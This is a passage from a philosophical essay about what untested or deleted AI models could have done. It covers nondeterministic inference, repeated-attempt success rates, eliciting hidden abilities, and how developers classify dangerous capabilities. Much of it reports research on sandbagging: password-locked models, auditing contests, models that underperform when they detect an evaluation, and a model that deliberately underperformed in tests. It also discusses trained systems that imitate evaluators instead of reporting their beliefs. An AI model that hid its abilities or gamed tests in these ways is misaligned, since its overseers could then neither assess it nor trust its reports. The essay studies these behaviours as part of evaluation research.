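- *Machinery.* A working computer would have done the calculation correctly if someone had started it.

The claim about machinery is a would-be, but it concerns computers, which people have tested at least as thoroughly as diamonds. So Peirce's later argument from a tested kind works here even if nobody has tested any model like Heron. The historical claim resembles a claim about how many words a burned letter contained. It must be about the parameters themselves, not whatever the company was calling "Heron" that day, because providers may silently change the model behind a name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns.

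The mathematical claim raises the question of whether a calculation has a result if nobody performs it. Quite possibly nobody has ever multiplied 48,271,903 by 77,160,452. The product still ends in 6, because 3 times 2 is 6, and anyone who says it ends in 7 is wrong even if nobody ever works out the other digits.

Intuitionists tie the truth of a mathematical statement to the possibility of proving it, so they don't accept that every such statement is true or false. But they accept that a given large number is either prime or not prime, because a mechanical method would decide it. Dummett drew a good deal on intuitionism, so an anti-realist of his sort could agree that Heron's calculation has a result. The anti-realist has difficulty accepting that there is a fact about which calculation it was. Nobody can identify it once every copy and every training record has gone, and Dummett explored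 the idea that the truth of statements about the past depends on the traces the past leaves.

Peirce's later philosophy also applies to unperformed calculations. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to recognise "ideal" experience as well as sensory experience. A mathematician has ideal experience when she manipulates a diagram or an equation and observes the result. On this view, working through Heron's parameters would have been a kind of experiment, and a claim about its result is a "would-be", much like the claim about the diamond.

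A conventionalist could reply that the rules of arithmetic don't fix a product until somebody works it out. Some philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein have said something close to this. But if they are right, the total of next month's payroll is just as unsettled as what the deleted model would have done.

### Rounding errors

The exact arithmetic matters because computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. If a computer adds 0.0016 and 0.0027 first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so adding 1 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back down to 1, and the same happens when it then adds 0.0027.

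*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how such differences affect a model's answers. It tested four models under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size (the number of questions processed together). The models always chose the highest-scoring token, so the choice involved no randomness. When one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, solved a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME'24 using BF16, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. Its accuracy didn't vary at all with a more precise 32-bit format.

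In one example, two runs produced the same text up to a point where the next word could be "know" or "have". One run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. The other gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent. The runs continued with different words, and their answers diverged from there.

In a blog post, the software developer Simon Willison quotes engineers who think a similar effect is the main reason public AI services give different answers to the same request (Willison 2025). The batch size keeps changing with the number of people using the service. So Heron's answer on a given afternoon could have depended on how busy the company's computers were, whereas a diamond resists a knife however many other stones the jeweller is testing.

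This makes "if the regulator had asked, Heron would have written this text" a little like Quine's sentence about Bizet. Whether it is true may have no answer until the speaker adds detail, though here the detail does settle it. Engineers can also remove the dependence on batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a method that does this and lets users fix the seed for each request. In its tests, the models ran about 34 per cent slower on average.

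### Chances and repeated attempts

The regulator is unlikely to ask about a particular seed. Without one, it seems wrong to say that Heron would have found the flaw on its first attempt, or that the stolen coin would have landed heads. But the parameters fix a probability. The computer turns the scores for the next token into probabilities, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If only one answer would have succeeded and it had three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.05, the probability of success was 0.02. If several answers would have succeeded, the probability of success was the sum of their probabilities. So the probability of success is also the result of a calculation that nobody performed, although usually a vast one.

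Even these probabilities depend slightly on the arithmetic. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports how much token probabilities vary with batch size on four kinds of processor. But probabilities are probably steadier than single answers. In the example from Yuan and colleagues, the probability of "know" moved by about three percentage points. That was enough to change the word for a model that always takes the top token, but if the model picked at random with the same seeds, the word would change in only about three runs out of a hundred. Small shifts can still build up over a long answer, and Yuan and colleagues warn that averages over several random runs may differ between set-ups.

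Suppose, then, that Heron had a 0.02 chance of finding the flaw in one attempt, and that each new attempt was independent of the others. With p for this chance and K for the number of attempts, the chance of at least one success is

> 1 − (1 − p)^K.

The chance that every attempt fails is 0.98 to the power K. The formula subtracts this from 1 to get the chance that at least one succeeds, which researchers call Pass@K. The table shows whether Heron "could do it" for different numbers of attempts and different thresholds.

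| Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one success | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | No | No | No |
| 10 | About 0.18 | Yes | No | No |
| 100 | About 0.87 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 200 | About 0.98 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An engineer who allows one attempt and an engineer who allows two hundred can give the regulator opposite answers without disagreeing about Heron, because they have chosen different rows of the table. But neither can choose the chances of success in the second column, and an engineer who puts the chance of success in ten attempts at 0.5 has made a mistake about the model.

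There can be good reasons to choose one row over another. If the bank locks out an intruder after three failures, the relevant chance is about 0.06. If a thief can copy the payment program and attack the copy for a month, a hundred attempts may be too few. Some limit on attempts is necessary, or even a program that types at random would count as able to do everything.

Extra attempts are useful only if someone can tell which ones succeeded. That is easy for a break-in, but a mathematician might have to read a hundred long proofs to find the correct one.

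The calculation also assumes that 0.02 is Heron's chance of finding this particular flaw in one attempt. It could instead be an average over fifty flaws, one that Heron always finds and forty-nine that it never finds. In that case, a hundred attempts at a flaw picked at random from the fifty would still have only a 0.02 chance of success.

### When the model uses tools

The regulator may be imagining Heron with the ability to run the payment program, read the error messages and search the web. Much of its input would then come from outside the model, and its parameters don't determine what a search engine returns.

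The disposition to succeed would then belong to Heron and its tools together. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, illustrate such joint dispositions with a battery, a wire and a socket connected so that they light any bulb screwed in. They find that none of the three parts, alone or in pairs, is disposed to light bulbs.

But each part also has a disposition of its own, as Barack and Jaegle accept. The battery is disposed to send a current through a wire. Heron's contribution was definite too, because the parameters, seed and arithmetic fix the next command for every possible series of error messages and search results. The surroundings determine which of those commands come up. Similarly, a chess player could in principle write down a reply to every move her opponent might make, and the opponent's moves would then determine which replies she used.

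To get a definite answer, the regulator has to specify the version of the payment program, the time allowed and what the search engine would have returned. Some conditions are hard to specify. If the plan had required Heron to email a bank clerk and persuade her to send a password, the plan's success would have depended on how she responded. Her response may be as unsettled as whether Jones was brave, but the uncertainty would be about the clerk rather than Heron.

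### Which kind of model Heron was

In practice the regulator will have to estimate Heron's ability from other models, as a jeweller judges one diamond's hardness from that of others. A diamond's hardness depends far more on what it shares with other diamonds than on differences such as size or colour, and a chemist can describe what they share in a few words, as carbon with a certain crystal structure.

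With AI models, nearly the opposite is true. Heron shared its architecture, the general arrangement of the calculation, with other models, but most of what it could do depended on its parameters, which were its own. Before training, Heron had the same architecture and number of parameters as it did afterward, but the parameters had random values, so it could produce only gibberish.

Trained models with closely related architectures can also behave quite differently. Yuan and colleagues tested two models from the same Qwen family, each with about 7 billion parameters. On the competition problems with BF16, the length of one model's answers had an average standard deviation of about 9,190 tokens across the 12 combinations, compared with about 211 for the other. This is partly because the researchers allowed the first model, which writes out long chains of reasoning, up to 32,768 tokens and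 the second only 2,048. But anyone who had tested one model and assumed the other would be equally stable would have been badly wrong.

After an exact copy, the best evidence might come from a version of Heron with a little extra training, although even brief training can target the ability in question. The next best might be a model trained on the same data by the same method but from different random starting values. Two such models may score about the same on a broad test and still differ on a single flaw. A model that shares only Heron's maker or product name provides even weaker evidence.

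Researchers could check how much weight such a similarity deserves by training twenty pairs of models, using the same method but different starting values for the two models in each pair, and counting how often both find the flaw or both miss it. If nearly all the pairs agree, the training method is a good basis for projecting the result to Heron. Such agreement is a better reason for the projection than Goodman's entrenchment, since words for types of AI model have hardly had time to become entrenched.

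The regulator can't use the check to decide which class to put Heron in, because Heron belongs to many. Suppose that nine out of ten models of Heron's size find the flaw, but only one in ten models trained on as little computer code as Heron does. Models that share both traits would be more informative, but perhaps nobody has tested any. The more exactly the regulator describes Heron, the fewer tested models fit the description, until it fits only Heron. Diamonds seldom cause this problem, because a jeweller who describes the stone more exactly still expects it to be hard.

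For a realist, this is a problem about evidence, because Heron's chance of success was 0.02 whether the regulator compares it with models of its size or with models trained on little code. Carnap has a harder problem because he relies on a law about kinds to extend the word to untested things. If two well-supported generalisations led to opposite conclusions about Heron, he would have to choose between them, and no fact about Heron would make his choice correct.

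### Having the parameters without knowing the ability

Suppose a cleaner finds a disk with Heron's parameters on it, but a court forbids anyone to run the model. An engineer who reads the disk has the whole categorical basis of Heron's abilities but still can't tell whether Heron could have found the flaw.

Unlike a chemist studying diamonds, she has no theory that predicts behaviour from structure. Researchers can sometimes work out what a small part of a model does, but that is much less than they would need to judge a complicated ability.

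Comparing the deleted model's list of numbers with those of tested models doesn't help much, because lists that look quite different can give models the same abilities. In many networks, an engineer can reorder the units within a layer, moving all their connections with them, and get the same calculation, apart from rounding. This moves nearly every number to a new place without changing the model's abilities. Barack and Jaegle make the related point that people may be equally intelligent even though their brains differ a good deal.

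The engineer could work through the calculation with a pencil and eventually learn what Heron would have written in reply to one prompt with one seed, but only because she would be running the model very slowly. To work out from the parameters whether Heron had an ability, without running it, she would need a shortcut through the calculation, and there may not be one.

The word "could" makes the engineer's task much larger, because the regulator may want to know whether *any* prompt would have led Heron to the flaw. If Heron recognised 50,000 different tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of just 20 tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The number is finite, so a realist can say that a prompt with a given chance of success either exists or doesn't. An anti-realist who demands a method that people could carry out in practice has a stronger case here than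 with a single calculation, which a computer can finish in seconds. If the court relents and the engineer finds a prompt that works reliably, she will have answered the regulator's question, but if a million prompts fail, another might still work.

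## Abilities that tests missed and later methods brought out

A model that fails at a task sometimes succeeds when researchers try another method. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, recall that language models did badly on several tasks in the BIG-Bench collection until researchers prompted them to write out their reasoning. The new prompt didn't change the models' parameters, so it is natural to say that the models could do the tasks all along. This is less clear when the second method is further training, which changes the parameters and may have created the ability.

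### Models built to hide an ability

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built models whose hidden abilities they already knew about. They trained each model to solve problems well when a password sentence appeared at the beginning and end of the prompt, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" It doesn't help solve any problem, so a good answer has to come from abilities the model already has.

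They say that a model *exhibits* an ability if it gives high-quality answers to a representative range of questions. It *possesses* the ability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, a prompt that includes a French dictionary isn't a reasonable way to show that a model can translate French words. An ability is *hidden* from a person who doesn't know any prompt that brings it out, so it can be hidden from an evaluator but not from someone who has the password. Whether the model possesses the ability doesn't depend on which person is using it.

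The researchers then trained the locked models further on correct answers, without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, one correct answer often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 were not much better than 4. Multiple-choice exam questions required a few hundred, perhaps because a single letter contains much less information than a whole worked solution.

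Some attempts recovered much less:

- *Mediocre demonstrations.* Training on answers from an older model, Llama 7B, made the locked models better than Llama 7B but often left them far below their level with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens the conclusions of tests like one in which Anthropic trained Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.
- *Demonstrations that the model imitates badly.* When the task was to explain what was wrong with a program, no number of reference explanations brought a model back to its password level. Explanations written by the original strong model nearly did.
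- *Rewards without demonstrations.* The researchers also let the locked models attempt problems and reinforced the successful attempts. This restored most of the ability to write and criticise programs, but worked less well in mathematics, where the weak model they were imitating was so poor that there were few correct solutions to reinforce.

When a method fails to bring out an ability, testers usually can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the method is inadequate. Here the researchers could tell because they had the password. A tester without it who concluded from one of these failures that the model lacked the ability would have been wrong.

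A conventionalist can accept that verdict because somebody did run the test with the password. If the researchers had lost the password before trying it, the case would have been like Peirce's diamond, which burned before anyone could test its hardness with corundum.

The experiments are weaker evidence about abilities that nobody hid on purpose. A password lock is a simple rule, and the researchers had trained most of the models to be good at the hidden task, which may have made the ability easier to bring back. They also worried that a lock added at the end of training might be unusually superficial, so they trained very small models with the lock from the start, on a toy task of applying simple functions to rows of digits. These models could still be unlocked, but it took two to four times as many examples.

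### Telling hidden abilities from missing ones

An evaluator who doesn't know whether a model is hiding anything has a harder problem. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to detect sandbagging, which means concealing an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which, Cedar and Oak, performed worse unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tasks.

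At first the second team could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine internal signals, but could not train the models. After its allotted 160 person-hours, it had correctly classified one of the five models. It was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was one of the two locked models.

The evaluators also strongly suspected that a model called Yew was hiding abilities. Yew was a small public model padded with extra layers that did nothing. The evaluators expected a model of its apparent size to do better, so they took some of its ordinary failures as signs of concealment. People can therefore wrongly infer a hidden ability as well as overlook a real one.

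In the second round, the team could train the models. It trained a model many times on one correct demonstration of a task. This brought Cedar above its password level on the tasks the team tried. The team ran out of time to train Oak on the one task where it was sandbagging, a set of hacking exercises, but the researchers later found that the method would have worked there too. However, models that were not sandbagging also improved, so improvement alone did not show that a model had been sandbagging.

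| Model and task | Gain from the password | Gain from one demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Oak, hacking exercises | 13 points | About 35 points |
| Baobab (not locked), difficult science questions | No password | 10 points |
| Small comparison model (not locked), reasoning problems | No password | 10 points |

Oak's result is puzzling because the training restored far more performance than the password did. The demonstration may have taught Oak something about the exercises, such as how to use the tools properly, or Oak may have had more ability than it showed even with the password. The password proves that Oak had at least 13 points of hidden performance, but it doesn't set an upper limit.

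Part of each gain may also come from how the team measured it. The team tested the model after different amounts of training and kept the version that scored highest on the evaluation. Scores vary by chance, so choosing the best of several will make even useless training look slightly helpful.

### Changing internal signals instead of parameters

Some methods bring out an ability without further training. Park and colleagues trained small image generators on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which none of the training pictures showed. They define a model as capable of altering a feature such as colour if it can produce such unseen combinations, whatever method the experimenter uses to get them.

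When asked for small blue circles early in training, the models produced something close to one of the familiar kinds of circle. Their output then shifted quite suddenly towards the right combination. At this point, Park and colleagues could get small blue circles by systematically adjusting the models' internal signals, but the ordinary request began to work only after more training.

Park and colleagues compare a model with hidden abilities to a bilingual person who normally speaks only one of her languages. A listener who has never heard her speak the other may underestimate what she knows. Park and colleagues worked mainly with toy pictures, and they hypothesize that generative models in general acquire hidden abilities in this way.

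Adjusting a model's internal signals doesn't teach it anything, since its parameters stay the same. But an experimenter who set every signal by hand could dictate the picture, which would then show her skill and not the model's. A single adjustment that works the same way for many pictures is much better evidence of the model's ability. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) mentions the related problem that editing an internal signal can change a model's output even if the model doesn't use that signal on its own.

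Researchers have since used interventions like this on locked language models. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) compares a model's internal states when it answers properly and when it underperforms. The researchers need only about 40 such pairs to work out an adjustment, which they then test on new questions. For a password-locked model, however, they get the proper answers by running it with the password.

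*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) objects that an evaluator who knows the password does not need elicitation. It replaces the proper answers with answers that the experimenter starts and the model finishes. This partly restores the ability, and the researchers can compare the resulting answers with the model's normal, poor ones.

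Researchers can make a locked model harder to unlock through circuit breaking, which trains its internal states, and not just its words, to differ when the password is missing. According to *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, the traditional way of steering a model through its internal signals largely fails on these models, and two newer methods that work on simpler locks have not been tested on them. Failing to find an ability by looking inside a model therefore does not prove that the ability is missing either.

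### Whether training revealed the ability or created it

Greenblatt and colleagues admit that, outside experiments like theirs, it is not always clear whether fine-tuning brings out a hidden ability or reintroduces one that the model had lost. If fine-tuning produces a second model, as Harding and Sharadin hold, we must then ask what the second model's success tells us about the first.

If a single worked program turns a poor programmer into a good one, most of the skill must have been there already, because one program is too little to teach programming. But a small amount of data can teach a small skill. In Taylor and colleagues' contest, most models scored close to 100 per cent at tic-tac-toe after training on one game, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could mimic a good player just by repeating the moves.

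A better test is whether the data could have taught the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues locked a single model in both mathematics and programming, and found that demonstrations in one subject also unlocked the other. Mathematical solutions don't teach programming, so the model presumably already had that ability. Similarly, after training on one science question, Cedar improved by 17 points on the hacking exercises and 41 points at tic-tac-toe.

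Bad demonstrations can be even better evidence of a hidden ability. On two of their four main tasks, Greenblatt and colleagues found that training a locked model on the weak model's answers slightly raised its accuracy. The locked model could hardly have learned to outperform the weak model from those answers, so the training had probably just disturbed the lock. This effect could make an elicitation method look better than it was, but they judged it too small to explain their main results.

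Random changes to a model's parameters carry no information about a task. Taylor and colleagues added such noise at various strengths and divided the best accuracy they got by the original accuracy. The average ratio was about 1.09 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where it was performing well. The difference was in the expected direction, but the results varied too much for the method to reliably separate the two cases.

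Even improvement on an unrelated task can be misleading. The small comparison model gained 10 points on reasoning problems after training on one programming example, the same as it gained from a reasoning example. It may have picked up a general habit, such as setting out its work more carefully. A lack of improvement on another task also doesn't show that an ability is missing. Training Oak on a reasoning problem did not improve its hacking, although Oak certainly had a hidden ability to hack.

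Researchers can also give the same training to a model that is known to lack the ability. If that model improves just as much, the training probably supplied the ability. But it is hard to know that the comparison model lacks it. Taylor and colleagues knew that their small model was not locked, but it may still have had abilities that ordinary prompts didn't bring out.

The researchers faced the same difficulty when they wrote the rules of the contest. They did not allow a supposedly honest model to score more than five points below the model it came from, because they had no reliable way to check that a model had really lost an ability rather than just failing to show it. Leaving a subject such as chemistry out of a model's training data altogether might seem to give a cleaner comparison, but that model might then learn chemistry more slowly for other reasons, such as having seen fewer scientific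 arguments of any kind.

These tests can make one answer much more plausible than the other, but they don't produce a sharp line. A woman who spoke French as a child may need a few hours of conversation to get it back. Her Spanish neighbour, who has never studied French, may need months, and an English neighbour may need longer. Most people would say the first woman knew French and the other two could learn it, but other people could fall anywhere in between.

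Researchers could plot a model's score after training on 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 demonstrations. For a fixed training method, the shape of this curve is a matter of fact, but people have to choose the number of demonstrations beyond which they say the model learned the ability rather than already had it.

### When being tested makes a difference

In the examples so far, experimenters added the lock that hid the model's abilities. A model might also behave differently because it is being tested. Greenblatt and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, which hid its cars' high emissions from testers, so the official tests did not show how the cars behaved outside them.

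Taylor and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which leading AI models showed signs of recognising an evaluation and behaved differently during it. In their own contest, a model called Oak did the hacking exercises badly when the description of its tools used the usual four-space indentation, and properly when it used two spaces. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* describes a model closer to the worrying case, which researchers trained with rewards to underperform when there were signs of an evaluation. In both cases people taught the models to do this, so the experiments show that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is. Taylor and colleagues thought in 2025 that models of the time would probably not get past even basic monitoring.

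Goodman's puzzle about "grue" has a practical side here because a model can contain something that responds to signs of a test. Nothing in an emerald responds to the date on which someone first examines it, which is one reason nobody seriously expects the next one to be blue. For a model, "harmless when tested and otherwise not" could describe a real feature of its parameters, and a long record of harmless behaviour in tests would fit that description as well as it fits "harmless".

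Training may not solve the problem. If a model almost never produces a good answer, reward-based training has little to reinforce. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model might perform well when it detects signs of training and keep sandbagging otherwise. They add that models that sandbag because of their own reasoning or goals may be harder to unlock than password-locked models.

### What reports of failure leave out

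A report that a model failed is useful only if readers can see how hard the testers tried to get it to succeed. *Frontier Lag* found that many academic papers leave out this information. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, which lets them work through a problem before answering. Among papers on such models, only 21.2 per cent of full texts and 2.2 per cent of abstracts stated whether this mode was on. Only 18.4 per cent of full texts gave the date of the evaluation. Yet the audit estimates that about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

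The audit did not repeat any of the experiments, so it doesn't show how many of the failures would have been successes with better methods. Some models may well have lacked the ability under every setting. But a reader who doesn't know whether the reasoning mode was on can't tell whether turning it on would be a new test or a repetition of the old one.

### A limit on getting a model to say what it knows

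Better reporting would not help settle whether training can guarantee that an AI system states its beliefs honestly. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe this problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

Suppose developers train a system to judge whether computer programs are correct, with a human engineer marking its answers. The engineer marks every training example correctly but would miss subtle flaws in some other programs. A system that reports whether it takes a program to be correct could then get full marks in training, and so could one that predicts what the engineer would say. The two would disagree only about programs that fool the engineer.

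The main theorem rests on these assumptions:

1. The system has a model of the world that gives each possible answer a probability, and its honest answer is the one that it considers most probable.
2. The system and its developers divide the world up in the same way, so that both understand each question alike.
3. In training, the system gets a reward when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess. Those guesses are always right in training, but the evaluator would make mistakes in some other circumstances.
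4. The training method does not favour one system over another if both perform as well as possible in every training situation.

Under these assumptions, training may produce either the honest system or the one that imitates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system could learn to predict, honest answers will sometimes earn less reward. Under some further technical conditions, every system that is good enough at earning the reward will then imitate the evaluator.

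The theorem limits only our access to the facts. Its first assumption is that the system has beliefs, and the proof shows that rewarding behaviour can't guarantee that the system will report them. Friedl and colleagues suggest further research on whether developers could do better with feedback based on what happens inside the system.

Someone who doubts that AI systems have beliefs won't accept the first assumption, but the two systems would still differ in how they would answer questions nobody has asked. Friedl and colleagues' definition of an agent specifies how it would act under every possible change in its circumstances, including changes that never happen. The theorem therefore assumes that there are facts about untested behaviour, so a realist can't use it to show that such facts exist.

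## Classifying a model's dangerous abilities before tests have settled them

A developer has to decide how carefully to guard a model before anyone knows everything the model can do. The safety documents that developers publish with their models contain three kinds of statement that readers can easily confuse:

- *A finding.* "The model can carry out serious cyberattacks." This is about the model.
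- *A failure to rule out.* "We cannot rule out that the model can carry out serious cyberattacks." This is about the evidence, and it can be true of a model that has no such ability.
- *A decision.* "We will treat the model as able to carry out serious cyberattacks." This announces what the developer will do. It may be wise or foolish, but it doesn't describe the model.

Guards who notice an abandoned suitcase at an airport can't rule out a bomb, so they clear the hall. If the suitcase turns out to hold shirts, nobody accuses the guards of having said something false about it.

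### Treating a model as dangerous

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal policy, sets two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical, and requires certain safeguards at each. In biology, High meant that a model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe harm. In July 2025 the company released ChatGPT agent, which can search the web and carry out tasks on a computer. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI says that it has no "definitive evidence" of this ability in biology but has "decided to treat this launch as High capability".

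OpenAI's main reason was that its earlier models were "already on the cusp" of High, and that several small improvements can together be enough for a model to reach it. This argument shows that a series of improving models will probably reach High at some point, but not that this model had done so. It is therefore a better reason for a precaution than for a finding.

The test results were mixed. On ten biology questions that required extensive searching of published research, ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while an earlier model, o3, averaged 1.5. But the testers had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours the newer model. On a set of virology questions, ChatGPT agent did no better than its predecessors. Experts who tried it thought it could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience, but it made mistakes that could delay them by months.

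Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI staff member who distinguished the evidence from the decision. He admitted that the company "can't say for sure" that the model had the ability, but thought releasing it without safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". NTI's *Risky Business* praises OpenAI for choosing the High classification without definitive evidence, and that praise would still be deserved if the model turned out to be harmless.

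### Tests that can only rule an ability out

In February 2026 OpenAI made a similar decision about the cybersecurity abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. A High rating in this area means that a model removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had studied past incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that they all required three skills: finding advanced ways to break in, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. It chose one test for each skill.

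GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. On simulated networks, for instance, it completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes success on these tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for High. The simulated networks had no defenders to notice and interrupt an attack, and an outside firm, Irregular, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a separate test of multi-stage attacks.

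If every model with the High ability would pass all three tests, a model that fails one lacks the ability, but passing all three means only that testers cannot rule it out. Concluding that a model lacks the ability also assumes that the testers got it to do its best, which the evaluators who cleared a password-locked model had failed to do. Apollo Research, another outside tester, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology.

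In its biology tests, OpenAI counts a refusal to answer as a success when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. This makes sense as a precaution, because it keeps OpenAI from mistaking refusals for ignorance. It would be a strange way to estimate what a model knows, though, because a model can refuse a question it couldn't have answered.

OpenAI ruled out High for the same model's ability to do AI research, a level it equates with a capable mid-career research engineer, because it thought the evidence allowed that finding. On cybersecurity it wrote only that it was treating the model as High, which was a decision and not a finding. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful. Fortune (2026) quotes him calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", and then explains that OpenAI believes the model is good enough to reach that level, so the magazine's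 readers were given the decision as a finding.

### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI changed the kind of statement it made about GPT-6 Astra in less than a month. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for the model. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal.

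OpenAI relied on preliminary tests and expert opinion, and it immediately paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still mentioned only "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the finding: "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) left out "believe" and stated that Astra "meets our Critical threshold".

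By then OpenAI had better evidence. Astra had a perfect score on a test of building attacks from known flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. While taking it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

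These successes are much stronger evidence than passing a merely necessary test, because Astra did some of what the threshold describes. But the threshold requires success against many critical systems, and OpenAI's examples cover only a few. The finding therefore extends to systems that nobody has set Astra to attack, as a jeweller's claim extends to diamonds that nobody has scratched. OpenAI also adds the condition "with the right tools and access", so the finding is about what Astra would do in suitable circumstances, not what it does for an ordinary customer.

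### One Claude model and two thresholds

Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, summarises its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 on its website. Its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make known weapons. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons. Readers could easily take the summary to mean that Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 crosses CB-1 but not CB-2.

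For CB-1, however, Anthropic's statement is a decision. Anthropic judges Opus 5.5 about as capable as earlier models that it had "conservatively treated" as having the ability, "so we treat it as having that capability". It used nearly the same words about Claude Opus 5 in July. In its summary for Claude Fable 5.1, it concedes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether *any* model passes CB-1.

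So the precaution for Opus 5.5 is based on precautions for earlier models. These may go back to May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 could give dangerous help with weapons, according to a summary of the company's *System card* (2025). This is a reasonable way to decide on safeguards, because those worth having for one model are probably worth having for a more capable one. But a long series of such decisions can make the ability look better established than it is, since none of them requires a finding that the model has it.

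Anthropic does make a negative finding on CB-2. Experts who tried to get dangerous help from Opus 5.5 found that it struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on summaries of papers, and made scientific mistakes that non-experts missed. Anthropic concluded that the model couldn't replace scarce human experts, but still restricted access to some of the model's biology skills. A developer can therefore take precautions against an ability it believes its model lacks.

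The evidence for such a finding comes largely from people's efforts to make the model succeed. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for the same verdict on Claude Mythos 5.1, points out that the verdict depends heavily on labor-intensive evaluations. The finding also depends on how the threshold is worded. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that CB-2 used to be about helping moderately resourced teams with expert support, and now requires a model to stand in for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but if the new wording is more demanding, a model with the same abilities could cross the old threshold and not the new one.

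Anthropic also extends its negative finding to models it considers less capable. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, scored below Opus 5 on most tests, so Anthropic inferred that it doesn't reach CB-2 either. But in one part of one test, Haiku 5.5 was better than Opus 5 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences. The inference is probably sound, because Haiku 5.5 had trouble using those predictions to design anything, but lower scores on most tests don't guarantee that a model is less capable at everything that matters.

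### When a precaution is worth its cost

A toy calculation shows how a developer could reasonably reach a decision without a finding. The numbers are invented. Suppose that a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 50 units if the model's ability showed itself in harmful use. If p is the probability of such harm without the precaution, the precaution saves 50p on average. It is worth taking when

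> 50p > 1, that is, when p > 0.02.

The probability p equals the probability that the model has the ability, multiplied by the probability that somebody puts the ability to harmful use given that the model has it.

| Probability of the ability | Probability of harmful use, given the ability | p | Average loss prevented | Worth a cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 7.5 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 1.5 | Yes |
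| 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.015 | 0.75 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.5 | No |

In the second row, the developer should take the precaution even though it thinks the model probably lacks the ability. In the third row, the developer may also be unable to rule out the ability, but the precaution isn't worth taking. Being unable to rule out an ability therefore doesn't justify a precaution without some idea of how likely the ability is and how bad the harm would be. If the possible loss were 5,000 units, the precaution would be worth taking whenever p exceeded 0.0002.

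A precaution that works prevents the harm that would have shown it was needed. If OpenAI's safeguards stop every novice who asks ChatGPT agent for help with a weapon, the absence of disasters doesn't show that the company was too cautious.

### What the probability is about

A realist about untested behaviour will say that the first column of the table gives the probability of a fact about the model. On this view, the model's parameters either give it the ability or don't, and the developer is unsure which.

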